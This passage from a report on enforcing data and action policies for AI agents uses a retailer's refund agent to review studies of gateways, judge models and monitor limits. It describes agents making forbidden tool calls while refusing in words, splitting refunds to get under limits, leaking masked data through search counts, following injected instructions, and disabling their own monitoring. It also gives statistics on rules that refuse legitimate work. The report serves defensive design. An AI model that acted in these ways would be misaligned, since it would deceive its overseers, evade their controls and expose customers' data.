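The fullest experiment so far comes from Millstone and colleagues, whose design earlier sections used as an example. They call the design Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE) because the rules and the agent's identity reach the enforcement point by a route that the model can't read or write. *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues, 2026) describes the system of this kind built by Redpanda, the team's employer. The experiment tested a simplified public version and used no data from the production system.

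### An owner's ceiling and a narrower agent policy

In OBPE, whoever is responsible for a data source writes an owner policy, which sets the most that any agent may do with the data. The team that builds an agent can add an agent policy, which can narrow those limits but never widen them. Suppose the retailer's data team writes the owner policy for the order database, and another team builds an agent for the Denver shop:

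| | Owner policy | Agent policy | Combined limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | All shops | Denver shop | Denver shop |
| Fields | Order number, date, amount, address | Order number, date, amount, card number | Order number, date, amount |
| Records per request | 500 | 100 | 100 |

The agent policy lists the card number, but the owner policy withholds it, so the agent doesn't receive it. OBPE requires a record to pass both policies' filters, keeps only the fields on both lists and applies the lower of the two caps. The order of the rules therefore makes no difference, and adding a restriction can't give an agent more access. Millstone and colleagues prove both properties for a model of the system, under assumptions that include complete mediation, but their proof doesn't cover whether the data team chose the right ceiling.

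IAM permissions boundaries work in a similar way, but OBPE can also edit requests and responses, as described earlier.

### The Jira and ServiceNow experiment

The team wrote 71 tasks for agents that use imitation versions of Jira, which tracks software issues, and ServiceNow, which handles requests to IT departments. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The team ran each task three times under each of 17 combinations of model and setup, for 3,621 trials. The main comparison was between agents with and without OBPE, all of which had the same six data-handling rules in their prompts.

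A trial counted as a security failure if protected data entered the model's context, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change took effect. Software checked each trial's records for these failures. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether the agent had done the task. A trial counted as "safe and useful" only if the agent completed allowed work with no security failure and without paraphrasing a protected fact.

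| Outcome | No data rules | Rules in the prompt | Prompt rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any security failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the model's context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the final answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful completion | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

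The prompt rules made the agents reveal much less protected data in their final answers, but barely reduced how much of it the models read. The rules prevented only about a third of the forbidden changes.

On 20 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 played an attacker that could rephrase its request for up to 15 turns. It caused a security failure in 74.9% of completed runs with prompt rules alone and in 0.9% with OBPE. The attacker didn't know the policy and didn't probe the software for bugs, so a skilled human tester might cause more failures.

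### Why the paired estimates are smaller

The failure rate fell by 57.4 percentage points, but the team's main estimate of the benefit is 41.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 27.7 to 54.9. The first figure counts all 71 tasks equally, although they are variations on 35 scenarios. Twenty-three scenarios contain a single task and the largest contains 12, so the largest counts 12 times as much as a single-task scenario. The main estimate pairs each task's results with and without OBPE, averages the differences within each scenario, then counts every scenario equally.

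On this basis, safe and useful completion rose by 21.8 points (interval 9.5 to 35.2), or by 19.1 points with GPT-5 as the judge. The paired figures are the better guide to how OBPE would perform in a new scenario. OBPE reduced security failures in 23 of the 34 scenarios with usable data and made no difference in the other 11. A bug in the imitation systems mishandled some searches in 116 trials, but excluding those trials only changes the main estimate to 40.5 points.

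### How much of the lost work was legitimate?

Task fulfillment fell by 18.2 points, but this doesn't mean that OBPE would block 18% of a company's ordinary work. The team chose tasks in which the policy had something to do:

| What the policy should do | Tasks | Fulfilled with OBPE |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the call unchanged | 5 | 90.0% |
| Allow it after narrowing the request or removing data | 54 | 71.7% |
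| Hold it for approval | 2 | 0% |
| Refuse it | 10 | 0% |

In 12 of the tasks, the policy was supposed to hold or refuse what the user asked for, but the judge still scored the result as unfulfilled. Safe and useful completion could rise while fulfillment fell because many of the tasks that agents completed without OBPE were unsafe. Most calls in ordinary traffic should pass unchanged, but only five tasks tested this, which is too few to estimate how often OBPE refuses legitimate work.

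The same choice of tasks probably inflates the benefit. A company whose agents rarely come across protected data would have far fewer security failures to prevent.

### Removing data and reviewing answers

The team also added OBPE's protections one at a time, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the prompt rules:

| Protections | No security failure | Task fulfilled | Safe and useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse calls, narrow searches, drop records | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
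| Also remove fields | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| Also mask fields and restrict writes | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
| Also mask patterns in text | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

Controls on whole calls and records protected fewer than half the trials. An engine that can only allow or deny would probably do no better on these tasks, because it must either release a useful record with the secret in it or withhold the whole record. The retailer should therefore check that a gateway can edit responses before buying it. The 100% in the last row shows only that the patterns caught the secrets in these tasks, and pattern matching has the weaknesses described in the section on data-loss prevention.

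Another setup left the tools unprotected and had Claude Haiku 4.5 review each message the agent wrote and replace unsafe ones. Security failures occurred in 58.6% of these trials, compared with 61.9% for the same agent with prompt rules alone and 0.0% with full OBPE. The reviewer sometimes replaced useful answers, so agents fulfilled fewer tasks with it (58.7%) than with OBPE (66.2%). It also made 930 extra model calls.

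This tests where the check happens more than how well a model can judge. By the time the reviewer read a message, the agent had already read the protected data or changed the record. A model that reviewed tool calls before they ran could have prevented some of those failures.

### What still leaked

In four of the 1,065 trials with full OBPE, the final answer contained an exact protected email address that had never entered the model's context. The agents inferred the address from the person's name and the company's usual address format, sometimes while explaining why they wouldn't disclose it. Two of these trials were in the main comparison and account for its 0.2% failure rate.

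In another trial, the agent searched a hidden email field and reported how many records matched. It found two matches for "@partner", one for "yara" and one for "singh". OBPE had masked the addresses in the response, but the database still used them to answer the search. This resembles the earlier example of working out a salary from two payroll totals.

The software that checked for security failures recorded none here because no exact address appeared, so the 0.2% excludes leaks of this kind. The two judge models looked for protected facts in any wording and found them in 1.6% and 2.1% of trials with OBPE and the prompt rules. A company could stop agents from searching hidden fields, round the counts, or refuse searches that match only a few records. Millstone and colleagues suggest similar defenses but tested none of them.

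### Refusing in words while making the call

Researchers outside Redpanda have also found that an agent's words are a poor guide to its actions. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models requests for forbidden data in fields such as medicine, finance and law. Some requests used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Across 17,420 results, every model sometimes made the forbidden tool call and then refused the request in its final answer. One model called tools to query and export clinical data while writing that it had to follow data-protection rules.

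A prompt that stressed safety still left 219 such cases. Under a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79.3% of the conversations where it refused in words, compared with 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some cases, the model may have read the data and then withheld it, which the study scores the same way. But the query still ran, and in a real system that could itself be a violation.

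The safety prompt did reduce forbidden calls. GPT-5.2 avoided them in 73% of conversations with the safety prompt, compared with 31% with a neutral prompt. Prompt rules did much less to keep data away from the models in Redpanda's experiment, probably because the tasks were different. Cartagena and Teixeira's requests openly asked for forbidden data, so a model could recognize the problem before calling a tool. In many of Redpanda's tasks, the secret was hidden inside a record the agent had good reason to open.

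With the neutral prompt, enforcement reduced the share of trials that leaked personal data into the answer by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although the study could have missed an effect smaller than 10 to 13 percentage points. The retailer should therefore expect attempts to continue after it turns enforcement on. Cartagena and Teixeira are independent of Redpanda, but they have an interest in this kind of product because the open-source enforcement library they tested is their own.

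### How often rules refuse legitimate requests

Cartagena and Teixeira also included harmless requests, and 3.8% of those trials triggered a rule. The rate was 0% for Claude and 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. Some of these blocks were arguably correct. For example, DeepSeek was asked for only one logging setting, but after retrieving it, tried to read the entire configuration, including secrets.

Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, tested which layers of control add protection, using artificial requests from several simulated customer organizations. Across ten sets of requests, role permissions alone stopped an average of 70.5% of attacks. A rule confining each user to their own organization's data raised this to 74.3%. An outside policy engine added another 2.3 percentage points but refused about 4% of legitimate requests. At that rate, a retailer with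 400 legitimate refund requests a day would wrongly refuse about 16. A company with well-configured permissions may therefore gain less than Redpanda's figures suggest.

Part of that policy was a risk score from 0 to 100. Lowering the score at which the engine refuses a request stops more attacks, but it quickly becomes expensive:

| Refuse requests that score above | Attacks stopped | Legitimate requests refused |
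|---|---|---|
| 90 | 73.7% | 3.6% |
| 75 | 74.6% | 4.7% |
| 60 | 83.0% | 18.6% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 37.7% |
| 25 | 99.9% | 89.9% |

The exact percentages mean little for a real company because Ali and colleagues generated the attacks themselves and filled in one part of the score at random. A better score would improve the trade-off between preventing harm and blocking work.

The team got better results on AgentDojo with two precise rules. The first allowed messages and payments only to people the user had named or people in the company's directory. The second allowed risky actions, such as deletions, only if the user's request contained a matching word. These rules blocked 523 of 588 harmful goals (88.9%) and allowed every necessary call in 91 of 97 ordinary tasks. They missed attacks whose harm was in the content, such as a phishing link sent to a real colleague.

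These results come from replaying AgentDojo's reference tool calls without a live model, so they probably understate how much ordinary work the policies block. FORGE's similar provenance policy lowered a live agent's score on ordinary tasks in the same benchmark by about 21 points.

### What restrictions cost coding agents

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how ordinary company security affected 12 coding agents on 89 programming tasks. The strictest setup removed administrator rights, made system folders read-only and limited network access to a list of approved sites. Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. The agent running Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest increase in cost.

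Seven tasks were impossible under the policy. On the other 82, success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, and removing administrator rights alone lowered it to 66.9%. Agents rarely gave up early. They often tried to build a replacement for whatever the policy blocked, then ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. Nobody had told them about the restrictions, so a short description in the prompt might have saved some of that effort.

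The losses were also fairly predictable. Success fell by 2 points on the 50 tasks whose reference solution still worked under the policy, and by 15.8 points on the 32 that needed a new solution. A company could run known solutions under a proposed policy first and adjust the rules that break them. The study didn't test how many attacks the restrictions would stop.

A denied call does not always stop an agent from completing its task. Palumbo and colleagues report that in FORGE's customer-service tests, agents still completed 76.5% of the airline trials and 82.4% of the retail trials in which the system had denied a call. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) and the FORGE tests both found that fixed checks can even raise task success.

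### The time that checks add

Policy engines return decisions in microseconds or milliseconds, but the rest of an enforcement system takes longer. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype with 25 OPA policies. The median time from the end of a logged operation to the enforcement action was 127 milliseconds, and the 99th percentile was 192. The prototype flagged a violation after a median of 8.4 milliseconds, so carrying out the response took most of the time.

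Calling a language model adds far more delay than running fixed checks. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), fixed checks added less than 10 milliseconds to an agent's whole run, while a single call to a model acting as judge took 1.2 seconds on average. The system consulted the judge on 3.1% of decisions, which kept the average delay to 0.073 seconds per run. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) compared defenses on AgentDojo and found that handwritten policies add very little time, while having a model write the policy adds more.

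Retries can add more overhead than the check itself. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that a rule-based guard named ToolGuard increased the number of messages in simulated conversations by 19% to 28%, because blocked agents tried again. The strictest level of *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on payment agents, refused every transfer, and models attempted 9,385 transfers in 4,960 trials at that level, or nearly two per trial. The retailer could limit retries by ending a task after several refusals.

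### Field data is missing

No company appears to have published how much harm its policy rules prevent or how much legitimate work they block in ordinary agent traffic. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists figures a company could report, including the false-refusal rate, the share of actions sent to a person, and the added delay as a fraction of an action's normal duration.

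The closest evidence comes from coding agents. OpenAI runs its internal Codex agents in a sandbox with fixed limits, and a separate model reviews requests to exceed them. In a sample from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of these requests, and 99.93% of all actions could proceed. If both rates describe the same traffic, about 8% of actions ran into the sandbox's limits. Fixed limits alone would have blocked all of these, including the 99.1% that the reviewer approved. OpenAI reports that sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often with the reviewer than when people approved every request.

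Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, either because most are harmless or because of approval fatigue. It also reports that business users who let a model handle approvals submit about 25% more code changes, but those users may have been more productive already. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic's finding that the model wrongly blocked 0.4% of real traffic and missed 17% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. All these figures concern a model's judgment about programming work, so they are weak evidence about rules for refunds.

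The retailer can estimate its own false-refusal rate from the dry run described earlier. Measuring prevented harm takes more work because a refused $750 refund could be fraud, a mistake by the agent or a valid claim, and someone has to investigate the order to find out.

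## Where do goals given in ordinary language escape the rules?

An employee of the retailer might tell the agent, "Sort out this morning's complaints and keep people happy, but don't give away more than we have to." This goal describes the result the employee wants and leaves the agent to find the steps. A policy rule instead names an action, such as "process refund", and fields, such as the amount and the order's age. No field records whether customers are happy or whether the retailer gave away too much.

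The engine can therefore approve every step of a job that turns out badly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce rules for agents, distinguishes action-level safety, which most systems check, from task-level safety. It concludes that no current system reliably connects the two at scale. A job can go wrong without an attacker, because an agent working hard to please a customer may take any route the rules don't block.

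### Permitted steps, forbidden outcome

Suppose a customer wants $300 back for a damaged coffee machine. The policy engine blocks a $300 refund because it exceeds the agent's limit, so the agent issues two refunds of $150. Each is within the limit, but the customer has now received $300 without the required supervisor approval. A limit on the total refunded per order would block the second refund.

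*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent exceeds such a total. The agent, running the small open model Qwen3-30B, shared calendar details for a user who had consented to only a limited total amount of disclosure. With only per-call checks, it went over the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each call with the task's purpose barely helped (20 of 60). A guard that kept a running total stopped every violation and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never went over the limit, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model.

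But a total covers only the tools that add to it. The agent could give $150 as a refund and $150 as store credit, or send a free replacement. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), described the same difficulty with a rule that bans a program from sending messages after it has read a file. There might be "many ways to send messages", some deep in the program, and the rule works only if its author finds them all.

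The retailer's best fix is to keep one running total of everything of value a customer receives for an order, and have every tool that gives something away add to it. Default deny helps because a new discount tool can't be used until someone writes a rule permitting it, and that person can also connect the tool to the total.

A $200 limit on a customer's total refunds hurts honest customers with large claims. Someone who bought two $150 blenders and received both broken is owed $300, but the limit blocks the second refund. The retailer could hold such cases for a supervisor, but the customer would wait longer and the supervisor would have more requests to read.

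### The right action for the wrong reason

A refund for a broken blender and a refund prompted by hidden text in an email can produce identical tool calls. The policy engine can check the arguments against its rules, but it has no trustworthy field for the reason for the refund.

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes tool calls that fit the tool's schema from calls that are acceptable for the task, purpose and destination. In its synthetic benchmark, agents broke an explicit policy in 40 of 90 restricted sessions. The paper's monitor checks a call's purpose, destination and individual fields before the tool runs. The token limited to one order, described earlier, gives the retailer part of this protection, but the customer's claim could still be false.

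The refund's destination is easier to control. *ToolFence* (2026) describes an attack in which the agent calls the expected payment tool but with the attacker's account number, so a rule that checks only tool names doesn't block it. The retailer can remove the account number from the refund tool and always return money to the card used for the purchase. Customers whose cards have since been canceled would then need help from a person.

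Some tasks need a flexible destination, so the rule has to approximate which destinations are legitimate. In a banking test by Yu and colleagues, the agent could pay only accounts that the user had named or that appeared in the transaction history. No money reached the attacker's account in 288 attack runs. In eight of them, however, the agent sent the payment the attacker had asked for to a payee already in the history, which the policy allows. The rule also blocked a legitimate bill payment because the account number appeared only in the bill. Without attacks, task completion fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, although with 16 tasks that difference could be chance.

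An agent can also wrongly justify an action by misreading an ordinary instruction. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two agents that took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. A company can block its coding agents from changing monitoring settings, but then a person has to make every legitimate change.

For refunds, the strongest fix is to require evidence that neither the model nor the customer can write, such as a warehouse record that the blender came back. Honest customers then wait for their money until the parcel arrives. The retailer might accept that delay for a $150 blender and waive the requirement for a $10 mug.

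### Words that match no field

Handbooks are full of words that people apply by judgment. If the retailer's handbook allows "a reasonable refund" in "urgent cases", nobody can translate that directly into code, because the order database has no column for "reasonable" and the retailer can't trust the model to fill in a field called `urgent`.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, counted how common this is in the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give their coding agents. The files contained 1,361 policies, meaning statements that require, forbid or restrict something the agent does:

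| What an enforceable rule would need | Policies |
|---|---|
| Nothing the system can observe, because the policy concerns reasoning, communication or style | 17% |
| Only the policy's own wording | 22% |
| Facts about the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite" | 53% |
| Facts about the current task, such as whether the user approved a change | 8% |

(Zheng and colleagues give the last three figures as shares of the 1,127 policies that a system can observe. The table converts them to shares of the total.) Only about a fifth could become rules without more information. Among policies about the order of events or the flow of data, 95% needed extra facts. A language model did most of the labeling, and people checked a sample of 100 statements. A company handbook may well have a different mix of policies.

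Missing facts about a project are fairly easy to supply, because someone can look up the test command and put it in the rule. Words such as "reasonable" are harder. The usual repair is to choose a stand-in that the company's databases do contain, and every stand-in gets some cases wrong:

| Handbook's wording | Possible stand-in | A deserving case it would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonable refund | No more than the price paid | A customer who also paid to post the item back |
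| An urgent case | The order contains medical or baby products | A heater that fails in January |
| A loyal customer | At least five orders in the past year | Someone who buys one expensive machine every spring |
| Our mistake | The warehouse has logged a packing error | A packing error that nobody logged |

The company can send the refused cases to a person. It could also have a language model judge the original wording, as Google Cloud offers for policies "too complex to hard-code" (the next section covers this).

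It could also leave the sentence out of the rules, which happens more often than passed checks would suggest. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) encoded only the parts of τ²-bench's customer-service policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. Its guard let through no call that the encoded rules forbid. A language model then compared the conversations with the full written policies. It found violations in 9.7% of conversations without the guard and in 5.6% to 6.5% with it, depending on whether the guard explained its refusals to the agent. The model makes mistakes, so these rates are approximate, but some of the remaining violations probably came from clauses that nobody had encoded. *Agenra* (2026), a paper on another policy language, notes that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy.

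### One tool that can do almost anything

The retailer's developers may be tempted to give the agent a general database tool instead of a dozen small ones. With it, the agent can look up an order, correct an address, add $300 of store credit or change a purchase date. Because the 90-day rule depends on the purchase date, an agent asked to "fix the customer's record" could make an old order refundable without calling the refund tool.

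All of these reach the policy engine as the same kind of action with one text argument. A browser tool can provide even less information. If its arguments are only a screen position, the same click could open a help page or confirm a payment.

Searching that text for forbidden words is unreliable, as with the shell commands described earlier. ActPlane avoids part of the problem by checking operations in the core of the operating system, so a ban on `git commit` also applies inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. The checks added 1.9% to the running time of agent tasks. But ActPlane still identifies programs by name, so a custom-made Git client would avoid the rule, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

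A better fix for the refund agent is to give it narrow, typed tools like those described earlier, with one each for looking up an order, adding a note and proposing a refund. If staff also want the agent to answer unusual questions about orders, the retailer can add a database account with read-only access to the columns the agent is allowed to see. But the agent then can't handle a job nobody foresaw, so a customer who wants two orders merged has to wait for a person to do it or for a developer to build a merging tool.

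Refusing everything that lacks a precise rule can cost far more than that. In a second experiment, Sankar and colleagues used DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and refused any call whose effects the guard could not model, such as a general shell command. Such calls made up 13% of those it stopped during attacks. The agents could read the customer's own records and public data but had no permission to change anything:

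| | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks placed directly in the prompt that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

Most of the lost work probably comes from the ban on changes, not from the refused shell commands. In the telecom tasks, where ordinary work required no changes, the completion rate stayed the same. A company that granted the permissions its tasks need should lose much less work, but it would also give attackers more permissions to exploit.

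*ToolFence* proposes that when a task needs a tool the original plan left out, the system should request a grant for that tool and fix the arguments it may be used with. The task can then continue, provided someone or something trustworthy decides on the grant.

### Conditions lost between agents

The employee now asks the support agent to refund the blender "once the return has arrived". The support agent can only read and write email, so it sends a payments agent the message "Refund $150 on order 12346", which omits the condition about the return. The payments agent has the right role, the amount is under the limit and the order is recent, so the engine allows the refund even though the blender may never be returned.

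Checking both agents' tool calls does not prevent this. Millstone and colleagues' system can apply the right policy to the payments agent if the platform reliably identifies that agent, but it does not secure messages between agents or recover context that the platform has discarded.

A better design keeps the conditions out of the agents' messages. When the employee assigns the job, the application could store a record like this one:

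```json
{
  "job": "4417",
  "order_id": "12346",
  "max_amount_cents": 15000,
  "requires": "return_received",
  "expires": "2026-12-12"
}
```

The platform attaches the job number to every call made for that job, whichever agent makes it. The enforcement point looks up the record and checks the warehouse system to see whether the return has arrived. Nothing the support agent writes to the payments agent can then remove the condition. FORGE's graph can serve a similar purpose because its rules can follow an approval through a chain of agents.

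Permission can also lapse between the handoff and the refund. If a supervisor approves a payment on Monday and withdraws the approval on Tuesday, an agent that acts on Wednesday should not rely on Monday's approval. Pandey and colleagues count this among the failures a monitor can catch, provided it can check who delegated the authority and whether it still holds. The retailer therefore has to check the approval again when it issues the refund, and a fault in the approval system will delay payments that everyone agreed to.

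The record can hold only conditions that someone anticipated. "Unless she has already had a replacement" would need another field, and "if his story sounds plausible" can't be expressed as a field at all. The application should send jobs with conditions the record can't hold to a person, which limits how much work the agents can pass along. The employee should also confirm the record before work starts, because a model that turns the original sentence into fields could drop a condition.

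### What no monitor of a single run can enforce

Better fields and narrower tools can close many of these gaps, but some goals can't be enforced by any program that only watches an agent and stops it. Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell, showed this limit for what he calls execution monitoring. The monitor follows one run of a system step by step and halts it before a step that would break the policy. It has no information about what the system will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

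Let S be the set of all runs the system could produce, and let p be the test the monitor applies to one run. A policy that such a monitor can enforce must meet three conditions:

```
1. The system satisfies the policy exactly when
   every run in S passes p on its own.
2. If a partial run fails p, every continuation of it fails too.
3. If a run fails p, some finite beginning of it already fails.
```

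Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties, meaning they forbid a definite bad event that nothing later can undo. "Never refund more than $500 a day" is one, because the refund that crosses the limit is the bad event. In theory, a monitor that keeps a running total for the day can enforce this limit even if the agent splits a refund in two.

A monitor can never detect a violation of "Every valid claim is eventually paid", because the agent could still pay tomorrow however long a claim has waited. The rule is therefore not a safety property. In a similar example from Schneider, a rule can restrict what a seller does after a customer pays but can't make the seller deliver. An agent that refuses every refund would fail at its job even though it would satisfy every prohibition the retailer has written.

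Schneider showed that an enforceable policy must be a safety property but noted that some safety properties still can't be enforced. Basin, Jugé and colleagues later worked out exactly which ones can in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), by separating events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A ban on refunds in the hour after a fraud alert is enforceable because the monitor can stop the refund, even though it can't prevent the alert. A requirement to answer every complaint within 24 hours is not enforceable because the monitor can't stop time from passing, so the retailer needs a reminder system for it.

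A monitor that can hold an action back and release it later, rather than only halt a run, can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that a gate in front of irreversible tool calls cannot enforce all of these policies. One example is a policy that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A monitor that can hold payments back waits for the confirmation and then releases the money. A gate has to decide at once. If it allows the payment and the confirmation never comes, it can't take the money back. If it refuses, it may block a run that would have complied. A retailer can require the confirmation before the payment, which turns the policy into a safety property but makes every customer wait for the confirmation.

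Secrecy in the strong sense fails Schneider's first condition. It requires that what outsiders observe does not depend on the secret at all, and nobody can establish that from one run. Imagine that the order lookup includes a confidential flag for customers under investigation for fraud:

| | First customer | Second customer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | $150, broken blender | $150, broken blender |
| Fraud flag | No | Yes |
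| Agent's reply | "Your refund will take three days." | "Your refund will take ten days." |

Neither reply mentions the flag, and the retailer allows agents to send either one. The difference between them leaks the flag, since a customer who knows the usual wait can guess why theirs is longer. In Redpanda's experiment, row counts gave away masked email addresses in a similarly indirect way.

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that judges an agent's runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm must pass every run, including those that leak. A single run can't differ from itself, so on its own it always satisfies the secrecy rule. Using a more capable model as the monitor doesn't change this. Agents don't always leak, though. The team found no leaks in 80 scheduling runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

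A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule than the one the company wants, as Schneider noted. It could block every email the agent writes after reading a fraud flag, which would prevent the leak but also block all the harmless replies. FORGE and Tether make a similar tradeoff by treating everything a model writes as depending on everything it has read. The retailer could instead compare replies across many similar claims, but only after the emails have been sent.

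The retailer could also remove the flag from the lookup, so that the agent's replies can't depend on it. The agent then couldn't take extra care with suspicious claims, so another program would have to send those to the fraud team first. Even this wouldn't keep the flag secret in the strong sense, because customers under investigation would still wait longer. As long as the retailer treats them differently in any way they can notice, it reveals something about the flag. Someone at the company has to decide how much is acceptable.

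## Can a language model enforce rules that code cannot express?

A policy engine can't enforce a rule that refunds must be "reasonable" because no data field records whether a refund is reasonable. A language model can at least try, since it can read the complaint, the conversation and the handbook. Google uses a model to judge each tool call. AWS lets a fixed rule use a classifier's score. Trident, a research system, has a model write a narrow policy for each task before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. These designs differ mainly in how much damage a mistake by the model can do.

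### A model that judges each tool call

Google calls its version semantic governance policies, and it was still in preview in November 2026. An administrator writes rules in plain English, and the system never translates them into a policy language. A model reads them again for every decision. Google Cloud describes the steps roughly like this:

1. The agent's model proposes a tool call, and Agent Gateway intercepts the response before it reaches the agent.
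2. The gateway uses the agent's identity to find the rules that apply.
3. It sends the proposed call, the rules and the chat history to the policy engine.
4. A judge model checks whether the call fits what the user asked for, and whether it complies with the rules.
5. If the call passes both checks, the response continues unchanged. Otherwise the engine replaces it with a denial message, and the call never runs.

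The comparison with the user's request is on by default and works even if nobody has written a rule.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, goes through Google's main example. A finance team's agent can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Its one rule allows unreleased quarterly results to go only to addresses at the company until the earnings release, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". The judge then gets three proposed calls:

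| Proposed call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email the results to the company's controller | Allow | The address is at the company |
| Email the results to an outside investor and copy a personal Gmail account | Deny | The rule forbids it |
| Delete the drafts in a folder, after reading a document with hidden text that orders this | Deny | The user did not ask for it, and no policy allows deletions |

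A fixed rule could stop the email to the investor by blocking all outside email, but that would also block harmless messages. Blocking only messages that contain the results requires recognizing the results in any wording, which DLP software's patterns and labels do badly. In the deletion case, the agent has permission to delete drafts, so an ordinary permission check would allow the call.

Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer quoted by Pogorelec, warns that verdicts may vary because they come from a probabilistic model. She recommends starting with a dry run and using other controls alongside the judge. The judge's only inputs are the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, so a developer has to put the earnings date in the instructions. If the company moves the earnings release and nobody updates the date, the judge will apply the rule to the wrong period.

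The judge doesn't check streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece as the model generates them. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, a streamed call produces either no verdict or an error. A developer who turns on streaming to make an agent feel faster could therefore remove the check by accident.

A deeper problem, shown in another of Google's examples, is that the judge accepts a user's unverified claim of approval. A rule forbids starting a marketing campaign without a manager's approval, so the judge denies the agent's call when a user first asks it to start one. The user then writes that a vice president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the judge allows the call. Google Cloud presents this as the system working correctly, but nobody has confirmed the approval with the vice president. The check reminds honest employees to get approval but doesn't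 stop someone from lying about having it. For large refunds, the retailer therefore still needs the separate approval channel described earlier.

Google's advice on wording also narrows the case for a judge. Google lists "a reasonable amount of time" and "angry shoppers" as wording that fails, because models do better with hard numbers. Its recommended rule for customer service caps account credits at $50 and refuses credit for shipping delays on orders less than five days old. Cedar could enforce both conditions if the application supplied the order date. The judge therefore seems most reliable on rules that code could enforce. It is most useful for rules that are clear to a reader but hard to turn into data fields, such as the one about unreleased results.

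### Classifier scores inside a fixed rule

AWS gives the model a smaller role. Since June 2026, Cedar policies on its gateway have been able to use scores from Bedrock Guardrails, a set of classifiers that look for harmful content, prompt attacks and sensitive information such as passwords (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026).

Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, published a working rule against violent content. Adapted to the retailer's outgoing email, it would look like this:

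```cedar
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"EmailTool__send_email",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<retail gateway>"
) when guardrails {
    BedrockGuardrails::ContentFilter(["VIOLENCE"], [context.input.body])
        ["VIOLENCE"].confidenceScore.greaterThan(decimal("0.2"))
};
```

The gateway sends the email's text to the classifier, gets back a score between 0 and 1, and passes the score to Cedar. Cedar compares it exactly with the threshold of 0.2, but the score itself is imprecise. In one of Jinno's tests, the gateway blocked the same Japanese threat three times out of four, probably because its score was close to the threshold.

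Because the rule is a `forbid`, the classifier can only take away permissions that other rules grant. If it misses a threat, the email goes out, as it would have without the classifier. If it raises a false alarm, the customer gets no reply.

The rule also fails more safely than an ordinary Cedar ban, which stops applying when a field is missing. Jinno wrote one rule to cover two services, but the gateway could not find the text to classify for one of them, so it refused every request to that service, including harmless ones. Writing a separate rule for each service fixed this.

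AWS can also check a tool's or agent's response, using a `suppressOutput` rule to withhold it if, for example, it contains an email address. The check runs after the action has finished, so it can keep a customer's details from the model but can't reverse a refund. It also needs the complete response, and when an agent streamed its output, the gateway blocked everything.

AWS advises customers to record scores and count the false alarms and misses at several thresholds before choosing one. An administrator can put a single policy in `LOG_ONLY` mode, so the retailer can test that policy while its other rules keep blocking calls. It doesn't need the second gateway that an earlier section suggested for testing one rule.

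Classifiers don't help with "reasonable", though. They recognize a fixed list of categories, and an overly generous refund isn't one of them.

### A model that writes a policy for one task

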